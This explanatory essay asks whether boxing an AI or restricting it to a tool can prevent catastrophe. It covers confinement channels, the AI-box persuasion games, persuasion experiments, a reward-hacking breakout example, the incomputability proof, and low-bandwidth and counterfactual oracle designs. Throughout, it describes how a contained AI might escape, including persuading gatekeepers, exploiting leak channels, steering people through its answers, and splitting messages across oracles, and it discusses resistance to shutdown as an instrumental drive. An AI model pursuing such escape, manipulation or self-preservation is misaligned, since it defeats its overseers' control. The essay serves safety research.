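# Can boxing AI or keeping it as a tool prevent catastrophe?

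## What do boxing an AI and keeping it as a tool mean?

AI boxing and tool AI are two proposals for getting the benefits of very capable artificial intelligence without letting it act freely in the world. Boxing, also called containment, means restricting the channels through which an AI can affect the world. The barriers may be physical, such as a locked room, or they may be software or procedures that staff follow. A tool AI computes options and reports them, and leaves every action to a person. People usually raise these proposals as objections to the warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They argue that the builders can simply keep the AI locked up or limit it to giving advice. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether through an AI's own actions or through people using it.

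In 2002 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, imagined a sceptic raising the boxing objection: why not keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its original programmers, until they feel sure that it is safe? *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online answer that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes later sceptics who assumed that anyone building an advanced machine would confine it physically and digitally, and would let it deal only with "highly trained (and suitably paranoid) gatekeepers".

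The other objection is that a much more intelligent program could work like navigation software, which finds routes far better than its user can but does not drive the car. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, raised this objection with the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the institute as a charity. The discussion site LessWrong credits him with coining the term "tool AI". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, dates Karnofsky's first use of the idea to 2011 and suspects that other people had proposed it before.

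### The warning behind the objections

Both objections answer a worry about a system that is capable but misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out the reasoning behind this worry, much of it taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The reasoning starts from the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, a very intelligent machine with a trivial goal, such as computing digits of π, will use its intelligence to pursue that goal rather than abandon it for human welfare.

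Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more resources. A machine whose goal is to compute π has a use for other people's computers and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though its goal doesn't mention people. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design, and the worry is that a capable misaligned system would not cooperate. Everitt and colleagues adopt a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

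None of this is a proof. The review allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others can trust it to honour contracts. It also reports little consensus on whether or when anyone will build such a machine.

The two proposals address different steps in the argument that AI could cause catastrophe. Someone who proposes a box can accept that the system may have bad goals, and tries to deny it the means to pursue them. In arguing for tool AI, Karnofsky disputed a much earlier assumption, that a highly intelligent program must have goals of its own.

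### One drug trial, several kinds of system

Suppose a company wants to plan the first human trial of a compound that may lower blood pressure. Somebody has to choose the starting dose, the number of volunteers, the hospitals and the conditions for stopping early.

The company could run a boxed AI on a computer behind an air gap, meaning the computer has no network connection. Staff carry the laboratory data in on a drive. A gatekeeper, who controls what passes between the AI and the world, reads the trial plan the AI produces and decides whether it leaves the room. A less drastic barrier is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a program can run without reaching other systems, although the machine it runs on may well have a network connection. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a short reference entry, lists two challenges for any such arrangement: preventing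 the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out.

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. For example, a researcher asks what starting dose of a drug would be safe, and the oracle returns a figure, perhaps with an explanation, then waits for another question. Its answer can still affect the world, because doctors may give a patient that dose.

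A tool AI would take the laboratory data and score, say, forty possible trial designs by cost, risk to the volunteers and the chance of detecting a real effect. It would then display the ranking and the calculation behind it. The doctors could change an assumption and run the calculation again, or reject all forty designs.

An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If it were told to run the trial, it would write to the hospitals, order the compound, book the beds, read the first results and adjust the dose, without waiting for a person to approve each step.

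Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one instruction. In the passage that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, both programs first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes of *A* and other actions that would also give a high *P*. He had written a simpler version in an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Its first line computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and its second prints the prediction.

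Writers often treat oracles and tools as the same thing. In 2011 Karnofsky used "Oracle AI" for a program that reports and does not act. A year later he separated the two, because the oracles he had read about were agents shut in a box or agents with a carefully designed goal of being helpful, whereas his tool had no goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes the broader view that an oracle could be a tool without being an agent. The word "oracle" therefore describes what a system outputs but not how it produces that output. A box can go around any of these systems, including an agent. For example, the company could run its trial-running agent in a simulated hospital network, where the beds are not real and the emails reach nobody.

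### Language models, scaffolds and tool use

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. On its own, it can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model information, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. In the drug trial, the model might write an instruction to email a hospital in Leeds. The scaffold would send the email, wait for the hospital's reply and include it in the model's next input. Without the scaffold, the same model would be a tool that drafts the email for a doctor to send or delete.

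Tool AI, in which a person uses the AI itself as a tool, has almost nothing to do with what developers call "tool use", in which an AI operates other software, such as a browser, a calendar or a program that runs code. Tool use is characteristic of agents. The two overlap slightly, since Karnofsky allowed that his tool might have a fixed set of simple, safe actions for collecting more data, such as sending queries through one of Google's interfaces. Beyond those actions, it would explain what further data it suggested collecting and why, and leave the decision to people.

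The timing of restrictions also matters. During training, software runs the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts its weights to improve the output. The developer then deploys the finished model by using it or selling access to it, normally with the weights fixed. A developer can box a system in either phase, but good behaviour in one does not guarantee good behaviour in the other. Donald Hobson made this point in answer to the forum question *Is keeping AI in the box during training enough?* (2021). He wrote that the training process evaluates a system only on its behaviour during training, so it cannot distinguish a system that always behaves well from one that behaves well in the box and badly outside it.

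### Why the proposals once seemed natural

When people first argued about boxing AI or keeping it as a tool, no dangerous system existed, and few expected one soon. Everitt and colleagues cite a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which asked about 550 people, most of them from AI conferences and societies, when human-level AI would arrive. The median answer in every group fell between 2040 and 2050. Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that designing safety tools for such machines seemed a bit like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was on the same call and now heads the AI company Anthropic, thought the whole vocabulary of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would probably not apply to what actually happened. With no real machine to examine, people reasoned about imaginary ones, which they could easily assume were securely contained or unable to act on the world.

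They also tended to picture a single careful project. The usual thought experiment had one machine and one set of keepers, so the keepers alone decided whether to use a box. Yudkowsky's sceptic of 2002 speaks of "the original programmers", as though there would be only one group and it would still be in charge when the difficult decision came. Yudkowsky's rules for role-playing the situation give one gatekeeper sole power over the AI's release. The Singularity Institute, as Karnofsky understood its plans, hoped to build and launch a safe agent itself. People did know that rivals might exist. Karnofsky reports hearing that teams would choose agents in order to outrace one another, and he answered that this called for security measures against anyone launching an unsafe one.

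Tool AI was an appealing idea because it resembled software people already used. Karnofsky's examples included Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka, and he wrote that every application he knew of worked in essentially the same way as Google Maps. Even IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could just as easily display its candidate answers with a score beside each. He concluded that people should by default picture advanced AI as giving advice without acting on it. A commenter under the reposted passage objected that agents were already common too, such as the scripts that monitor servers and send emails, and the robot that cleaned his living room. Still, the most impressive programs that the public was likely to have used in 2012 mostly only displayed their results.

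### Four points of judgement

Whether boxing or tool AI could prevent a catastrophe depends on four separate matters.

1. Can it be built? A box needs barriers that a capable system cannot break or get around, and a gatekeeper whom it cannot talk round. A tool AI needs to be highly intelligent and still do nothing except report.
2. Does it stay useful? The restricted system has to do enough of the work that people wanted an advanced AI for in the first place.
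3. Will everyone who matters adopt it? That means everyone able to build or run a system that could cause a catastrophe, including people in a hurry and people who think the danger imaginary.
4. Would it be enough? Even if the restriction works and everyone accepts it, a catastrophe might still come about by another route, such as a person who puts the AI's advice to terrible use.

A proposal can do well on some of these points and badly on others. Yudkowsky's example is a computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete with nobody allowed near it. This would be easy to build and the AI inside would hurt no one, but it couldn't plan a drug trial either, so no company has a reason to want it. The forum post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* argues that a contained oracle limited to text and images could still do valuable research and would earn its makers hundreds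 of billions of dollars. The post concedes that the oracle would be "less valuable and less marketable" than an unrestricted system. Such an oracle seems to do fairly well on the second point, but the third is in some doubt.

Tool AI can also succeed under one heading and fail under another. Everitt and colleagues report that Bostrom and Gwern worry people may be unable to resist building agents, even if a safe tool is possible in theory. That worry is about adoption, and someone can share it while believing that Karnofsky was right about the engineering. Karnofsky raised a doubt under the fourth heading before he published the proposal. He told Tallinn that a program that only predicted and printed would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program itself.

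An argument against one claim therefore does not necessarily refute the others. Showing that a clever machine could talk its way past any gatekeeper refutes boxes that depend on gatekeepers, but the argument does not apply to a program with no motive to leave. The fact that companies sell agents is evidence about what companies will adopt, but hardly any evidence about whether a tool would have worked. Success on one claim does not establish the others either. If one laboratory builds a sandbox that nothing can escape, its own AI may be safe to study, but a rival laboratory could still connect a similar model to the internet.

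## Could a box hold a system cleverer than its keepers?

The theory of boxing began in computer security, with programs that had no intelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, as a firm might run its payroll through tax software. The customer wants the output but also wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

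He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other memory that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels have a proper use but can carry extra information. The program's owner has to see a bill, for instance, and the amount can encode a little of the data. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine.

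Total isolation would close every channel, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because a program relies on the machine's supervising software even to read its input. The supervisor therefore has to guard each channel, and whoever writes it must first list them all. Lampson gave six examples, which were all he could think of, and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Still, he thought that simple principles might block the leaks on his list, and that a customer who found this too expensive could settle for limiting how fast the data leaked.

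In Lampson's problem, a person plans the leak in advance and the program carries it out. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered a system that plans its own escape in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who believed that rules or physical confinement would let people use the results of superhuman machines safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners in a house, with a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would then be about 114 years for the prisoners. Given years of their own time, Vinge argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. In Lampson's terms, this escape uses a legitimate channel, because the masters wanted advice.

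The analogy is weaker than it looks, because more time to think does not supply facts. A prisoner who knows nothing about the lock or the masters may have little to reason from, even after a century. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to use that kind of ignorance. In a talk reported in the blog post *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed evolving AI inside a virtual world that people would create and monitor. The world would contain no "red pills", a term from the film *The Matrix* for whatever reveals to people that their reality is a simulation. Lampson had wanted to stop information getting out, and Chalmers wanted to stop it getting in as well, so that the system would never learn that there was an outside. But in *The Singularity* (2010), the paper that grew out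 of the talk, he wrote that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best human minds, would almost certainly escape from a virtual world if it wanted to. Monitoring is itself a channel, since what the watchers see affects what they do next.

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed physical security, a general design for an oracle, and psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit through social engineering, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. Social engineering means getting past security by manipulating the people who run it. *Thinking inside the box* treats an oracle as probably safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The three researchers called their survey of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise", but still wanted physical controls in every case. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer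 scientist who also wrote on confinement in 2012, proposed a drastic remedy for manipulation, which was to let the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. This would make it hard for the system to argue with anyone, but would also limit its ability to explain anything.

### Physical, software and human failures

By 2016 the subject had moved from thought experiments towards engineering. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked what a container would need to let researchers test a system whose abilities and goals they did not yet know. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.) Besides the obvious step of blocking the internet, the container must keep the system from altering the logs that researchers read, shut it down if it starts exploring where it should not, let researchers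 repeat a test exactly, and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards.

In their example, a breakout could start without any hostility from the system. Researchers train it to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs in such games that let them skip levels or set the score directly. A capable system would find these bugs too, and would have no reason to treat them differently from the rest of the game. Using them would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. If flaws in the software around the game allowed an even higher score, the same search would lead the system out of the game and onto the server.

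Babcock and colleagues think an air gap, the physical barrier people usually have in mind, is harder to maintain than it sounds. Developers under pressure may connect machines to get round a technical problem, and electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can carry information. Shielding against those signals exists, but few organisations outside the military use it. An air gap also doesn't prevent logs from being falsified, and a researcher who reads a falsified log may decide that the system is safe and remove the gap.

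Software barriers include sandboxes and virtual machines, which imitate one computer inside another. They fail through programming errors. When Babcock and colleagues wrote, security researchers were still finding new errors in the leading products of both kinds, and no available software met all the requirements. Babcock and colleagues believed that a team could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new parts, if it stacked several barriers so that a flaw in one would not be fatal.

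People can cause a box to fail through carelessness or impatience, as well as by being persuaded to open it. A container enforces rules about who may communicate with the system, but people write those rules and can change them. Much of the argument about boxing has been about one case, in which the system talks its gatekeeper into opening the box.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tried to settle that case by acting it out. His opponents said they could not imagine any words that would make them release an AI once they had resolved not to. In 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with a sceptic as gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end.

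Yudkowsky wrote out fuller rules after the second game. The player acting as the AI may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to let the AI out, so tricking them into typing the words of release does not count, and neither does smuggling out a dangerous blueprint. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may otherwise resist however they like, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say they have provided one, and both treat it as real. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

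Yudkowsky played five games in all. He described the last three in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he says that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and that he checked they could afford to lose the money.

| Game | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI released |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | AI released |
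| Third | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | AI released |
| Fourth | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | AI kept in |
| Fifth | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | AI kept in |

He stopped after the second defeat, writing that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

The three releases show that someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can still be persuaded. They don't support much more than that. With only five games, three releases would fit an underlying success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people. They were volunteers interested in Yudkowsky's ideas. His policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing, though he suspected that the later, paying players were merely curious.

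Money may also have mattered, since both defeats came against people who stood to lose thousands of dollars. Shulman, who released the AI at high stakes, said afterwards that he had deliberately gone in indifferent to the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Gatekeepers of an actual machine would have a far stronger motive to refuse, though they might also have a stronger motive to agree if the machine offered a cure they could check.

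Secrecy weakens the evidence more than the small sample does. Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret because he expected readers to say they wouldn't have fallen for that argument. But without a transcript, nobody can tell whether whatever persuaded a gatekeeper would also work on a laboratory guard or worked only because it was a game. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

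Other people's games have been inconclusive. A player with the pseudonym Tuxedage reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage wondered whether skill or luck explained the result, then accepted the two highest bids from many challengers and lost both games as the AI. One of those gatekeepers had paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if persuaded.

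The games also left out most features of a real laboratory. A laboratory could make persuasion harder by requiring several people, rather than one, to agree to a release. But it also has cleaners, contractors and ambitious managers, any of whom might do something foolish even without the authority to release the system.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

There is now much better evidence on whether AI can out-argue people, although it comes from a different situation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. Each participant was randomly assigned either a human persuader or one of several leading AI models, and wasn't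 told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chats did. They also beat every group of human persuaders, even though the humans could earn bonuses, up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the random laypeople.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
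| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top scorers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 4.6 |

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent in the groups that talked to people. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

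To try to close the gap, the team gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. On the team's measure for this comparison, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. Restricting the AI worked better. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the team held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the quantity of information, since the unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

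These participants were paid survey-takers with nothing to guard, and nobody had warned them that their partner might try to manipulate them. Changing a rating after a median of 14 minutes' chat is a much smaller step than breaking a security rule. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But fading matters less for a box than for an election, because a gatekeeper needs to give in only once.

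The result about speed is probably the most useful one for anyone designing a box. The experiments suggest that keepers could remove a real part of a system's advantage by limiting how much it writes and how quickly. But the restricted models were still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters were after weeks of preparation. The restriction also applied only to the text the models produced, so it offers no protection against Vinge's prisoner, who gains from thinking quickly and could send out the resulting advice as slowly as the masters wanted.

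### The proof that harm is incomputable

Anecdotes and experiments leave open what a better box might do. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claimed to settle the question mathematically. Their argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of finding a procedure that always finishes and correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

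Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Roughly, if there were one, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

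1. Suppose there is a procedure, *Harm*(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has stopped, performs an action that certainly harms people.
3. Running *T* hurts nobody, because *T* runs in isolation. *HaltHarm* reaches the harmful action only if *T* stops. So *HaltHarm* harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
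4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*, with *T* and *I* as the input. If the result is "harmful", *T* stops. If it is "harmless", *T* runs for ever.
5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so *Harm* would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, *Harm* cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, given suitable input. No procedure could then correctly judge, for every possible input, whether even that one machine would cause harm, so the paper concludes that containment is incomputable.

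The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof shows. The proof rules out a test that gives the right verdict in every case, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 nobody knew whether the best five-state program on record, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, could be beaten. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it could not, ruling out the remaining candidates with methods that work on some programs but not others.

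Their definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because it requires the keepers to permit everything harmless. Real keepers can block any action they have failed to prove safe, even if that blocks some harmless ones. They can also impose a time limit, so that they need to know only what the program will do before the limit, not whether it would ever stop.

Most boxes work by cutting the program's connections, which doesn't require predicting what the program will do. The third step of the proof even assumes that running an isolated program hurts nobody, which is what a defender of boxing hopes to achieve in practice.

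The argument still supports a warning about safety tests. Engineers prove that certain restricted programs, such as some used in train scheduling, behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such methods cannot cover a machine that takes in the state of the world and works on epidemics or poverty. Nobody has a precise definition of harm to check such a machine against, either. Anyone who hopes to release a boxed system once a test shows it is safe should not expect a perfect test. This is a reason to doubt that the system should be released, but it does not show that the system can get out by itself.

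### What the keepers have on their side

The best case for boxing starts from the keepers' advantages over the system. They build the container before the system exists and choose what the system knows, so they could give it chemistry data and nothing about the building, the network or the staff. Bostrom's list of control methods, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes running the system on inferior hardware or data and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically if it shows signs of danger. The keepers can also rehearse by putting a human security expert in the system's position to see how far the expert gets, as Babcock and colleagues suggest.

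The system, by contrast, may have to succeed at the first attempt against defences it has never seen. Its intelligence can help it escape only if there is a way out. So someone can be impressed by the AI-box games and still favour boxes, as Shulman did after releasing the AI in one. He thought boxing would work better on systems only modestly more capable than people, but that it was cheap and might help with a wider range of systems.

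Using several barriers strengthens the case further. If three barriers each had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. One administrator may be able to switch off all three, and staff who are mistaken about the system may relax them all at once. Babcock and colleagues say it is especially important to defend against attacks that work through the system's output, because these can bypass several barriers at once.

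Unknown flaws are a more serious difficulty. The keepers can set rules only for the channels they know about. Lampson doubted that anyone could ever list them all, and there is more reason for doubt when the system inside may be better than its keepers at finding the ones they missed. Tripwires have the same weakness, since somebody has to guess in advance what trouble will look like. Shutting the system down works if the keepers notice the problem while the system is still inside, but if people have already acted on its advice, shutting it down doesn't undo the result.

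The risk of escape also accumulates over time. If the chance of an escape on any one day were only 1 in 10,000 and stayed the same, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be about 31 per cent. In practice, the daily chance would change. Keepers would lower it by repairing the flaws they find, but it could rise as staff get used to a machine that has never caused trouble, or if the next version of the system is more capable.

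Wiping the system's memory after each task would help, because the system could not then spend years studying its keepers. Lampson had already made this his first condition, requiring that a confined program keep nothing from one use to the next. But a system without lasting memory would be poorly suited to a research project that takes years. Its keepers would also remember what it had told them, so its influence on them could still build up.

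The case for a box is therefore strongest for a short test, with little output, of a system not much more capable than its keepers, and weakest for years of open conversation with one that far exceeds them. The keepers may not know which situation they are in, because they run the tests partly to find out how capable the system is. Babcock and colleagues noticed that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may not be safe themselves.

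## Can a boxed AI be useful and still be safe?

Even if developers build a box that nothing can break out of, they still have to get some use from the AI inside. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares, describes Yudkowsky's AI buried in concrete as "safe, but useless". People who build such systems want cures and new technology from them, so they have to let something out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can do harm through any channel that lets it do good.

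Their example is an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Its keepers hope she can get technology from it that no human could have invented. To do so, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI will in effect be acting through her.

Suppose Alice is a chemist, and the AI gives her sixty steps for making a better blood-pressure drug. She can check that she is heating the right mixture to the right temperature, but she can't tell why the thirty-first step matters or what else the finished compound will do in the body. If the AI has designed the compound to do something else, she will make it without the AI ever leaving its box.

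Yudkowsky and Soares write that people often mistake this argument for a narrower claim about manipulating gatekeepers. Nobody has to talk Alice into breaking a rule, and replacing her with someone more stubborn wouldn't help, because she is doing what the keepers hired her to do.

They conclude that the keepers are no longer safe once they let the AI affect the world. But more usefulness doesn't always mean more danger. An answer may be too short to contain a plan, or the AI may gain nothing by giving a bad answer. Alice may also be able to check an answer without understanding how the AI reached it.

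### Choosing from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracles meant to be both safe and useful. It deliberately assumes a hard case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead to its release. The box is perfect except that people read the answers, so an ordinary oracle would give an answer that frees it.

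Their low-bandwidth oracle can't give that answer, because it can only choose from a list of answers. Its keepers write the list in advance and leave out anything that might lead to an escape. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

One bit of information settles a choice between two answers, and each further bit doubles the number of possible answers, so a choice among 1,024 (2^10) answers carries 10 bits. The drug company could list 1,024 compounds that its chemists already know how to make and ask the oracle to name the most promising one. Before asking, it could have toxicologists check the whole list and remove anything alarming.

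Free text carries far more information. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted AI models wrote replies of about 300 words. If there were only four sensible choices for each word, a 300-word reply could be written in 4^300, or 2^600, ways, so it could carry 600 bits. That number of possible replies has 181 digits, and no team of toxicologists could read them all beforehand.

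The number of bits in an oracle's answer measures how finely the oracle can steer people, but not how much harm the answer can do. One bit can do great harm if the question is whether to launch a missile. An oracle choosing among 1,024 compounds can name the worst of them, so its keepers need a list on which even the worst item is tolerable.

The design also depends on how the oracle is rewarded. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle has to pick the share from a list that will do best over the next week. It gets 1 for the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others. They require that the oracle maximise only the reward for its next answer. If it also tried to maximise later rewards, it could split a dangerous message across several answers that are each harmless.

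Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the keepers trust messages of at most 5 bits, enough for 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, since 32 × 32 is 1,024. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they start the second oracle. But if they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a message that frees both oracles.

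A low-bandwidth oracle is a poor choice for questions where giving an answer helps make it true. If it names a share and investors rush to buy, the price may rise because of the answer. It does better with questions that people can break into small parts and check one at a time. It can also help with some matters of judgement, such as which research project deserves money. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle based on the difference in their results.

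It cannot suggest anything that nobody has put on the list, and Alice's sixty steps would not be on it. The company may learn which of its known compounds to try first, which could save years of work, but not find a compound that its chemists had never thought of.

### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the counterfactual oracle's motive for manipulating people, so that it can safely give answers of any length.

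After the oracle answers, a random process determines whether anyone will see the answer. Usually the keepers switch the oracle off, give it no reward and only then read what it wrote. On rare occasions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the event in question and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rule is:

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

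Here *R* is the reward, *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *S* measures how close *o* is to *F*. *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, so the oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, whatever it leads them to do.

*S* must be a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets its best average score by reporting the value it expects. One such rule is 100 − (*F* − *o*)². Suppose the company asks by how many points its drug will lower patients' blood pressure in a planned trial, and that one answer in a hundred goes unread. The oracle considers falls of 4 and 8 points equally likely. It could report its honest expectation of 6, exaggerate to 8, or report 20 in the hope that excited managers will give it more computers.

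| Answer | Score if the fall is 4 | Score if the fall is 8 | Average score in an erasure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 84 | 100 | 92 | 0.92 |
| 20 | −156 | −44 | −100 | −1.00 |

The expected reward is the average score multiplied by the 1 in 100 chance of an erasure. An answer of 20 might get the oracle its computers in the other 99 cases, but the reward in those cases is zero. In an erasure, the answer can't influence anyone and scores badly, so an oracle whose only goal is *R* will answer 6.

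That "only" is a large assumption. The keepers can choose what to reward, but they may not know what goals the system has. Hobson's doubt about judging a system by its behaviour in training applies here too. An oracle that wanted to escape for its own sake would accept a poor score in one case out of a hundred. The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation, since it receives the oracle's output directly in an erasure.

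Keeping the oracle safe is inconvenient for the company. When an erasure happens, the company must still run the trial, or there will be no true value to compare with the answer. It must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Feedback is also slow. With one erasure in a hundred, the oracle learns from about one question in a hundred, and a question about the next ten years takes ten years to score.

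The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them, which may differ from what happens when the company does. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 made 7.8. Over training, the network's error fell to zero for the unseen forecasts but not for the seen ones. The network was much too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment measured a drawback of the design but did not test its safety.

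A counterfactual oracle could forecast the results of the drug trial but would be little help in inventing the drug. To score a recipe during an erasure, an automatic laboratory would have to make and test the compound without anyone reading the recipe. The laboratory would then be following the AI's instructions blindly, as Alice did.

### When checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 requires a search, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes only one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the numbers came from a friend or a hostile superintelligence.

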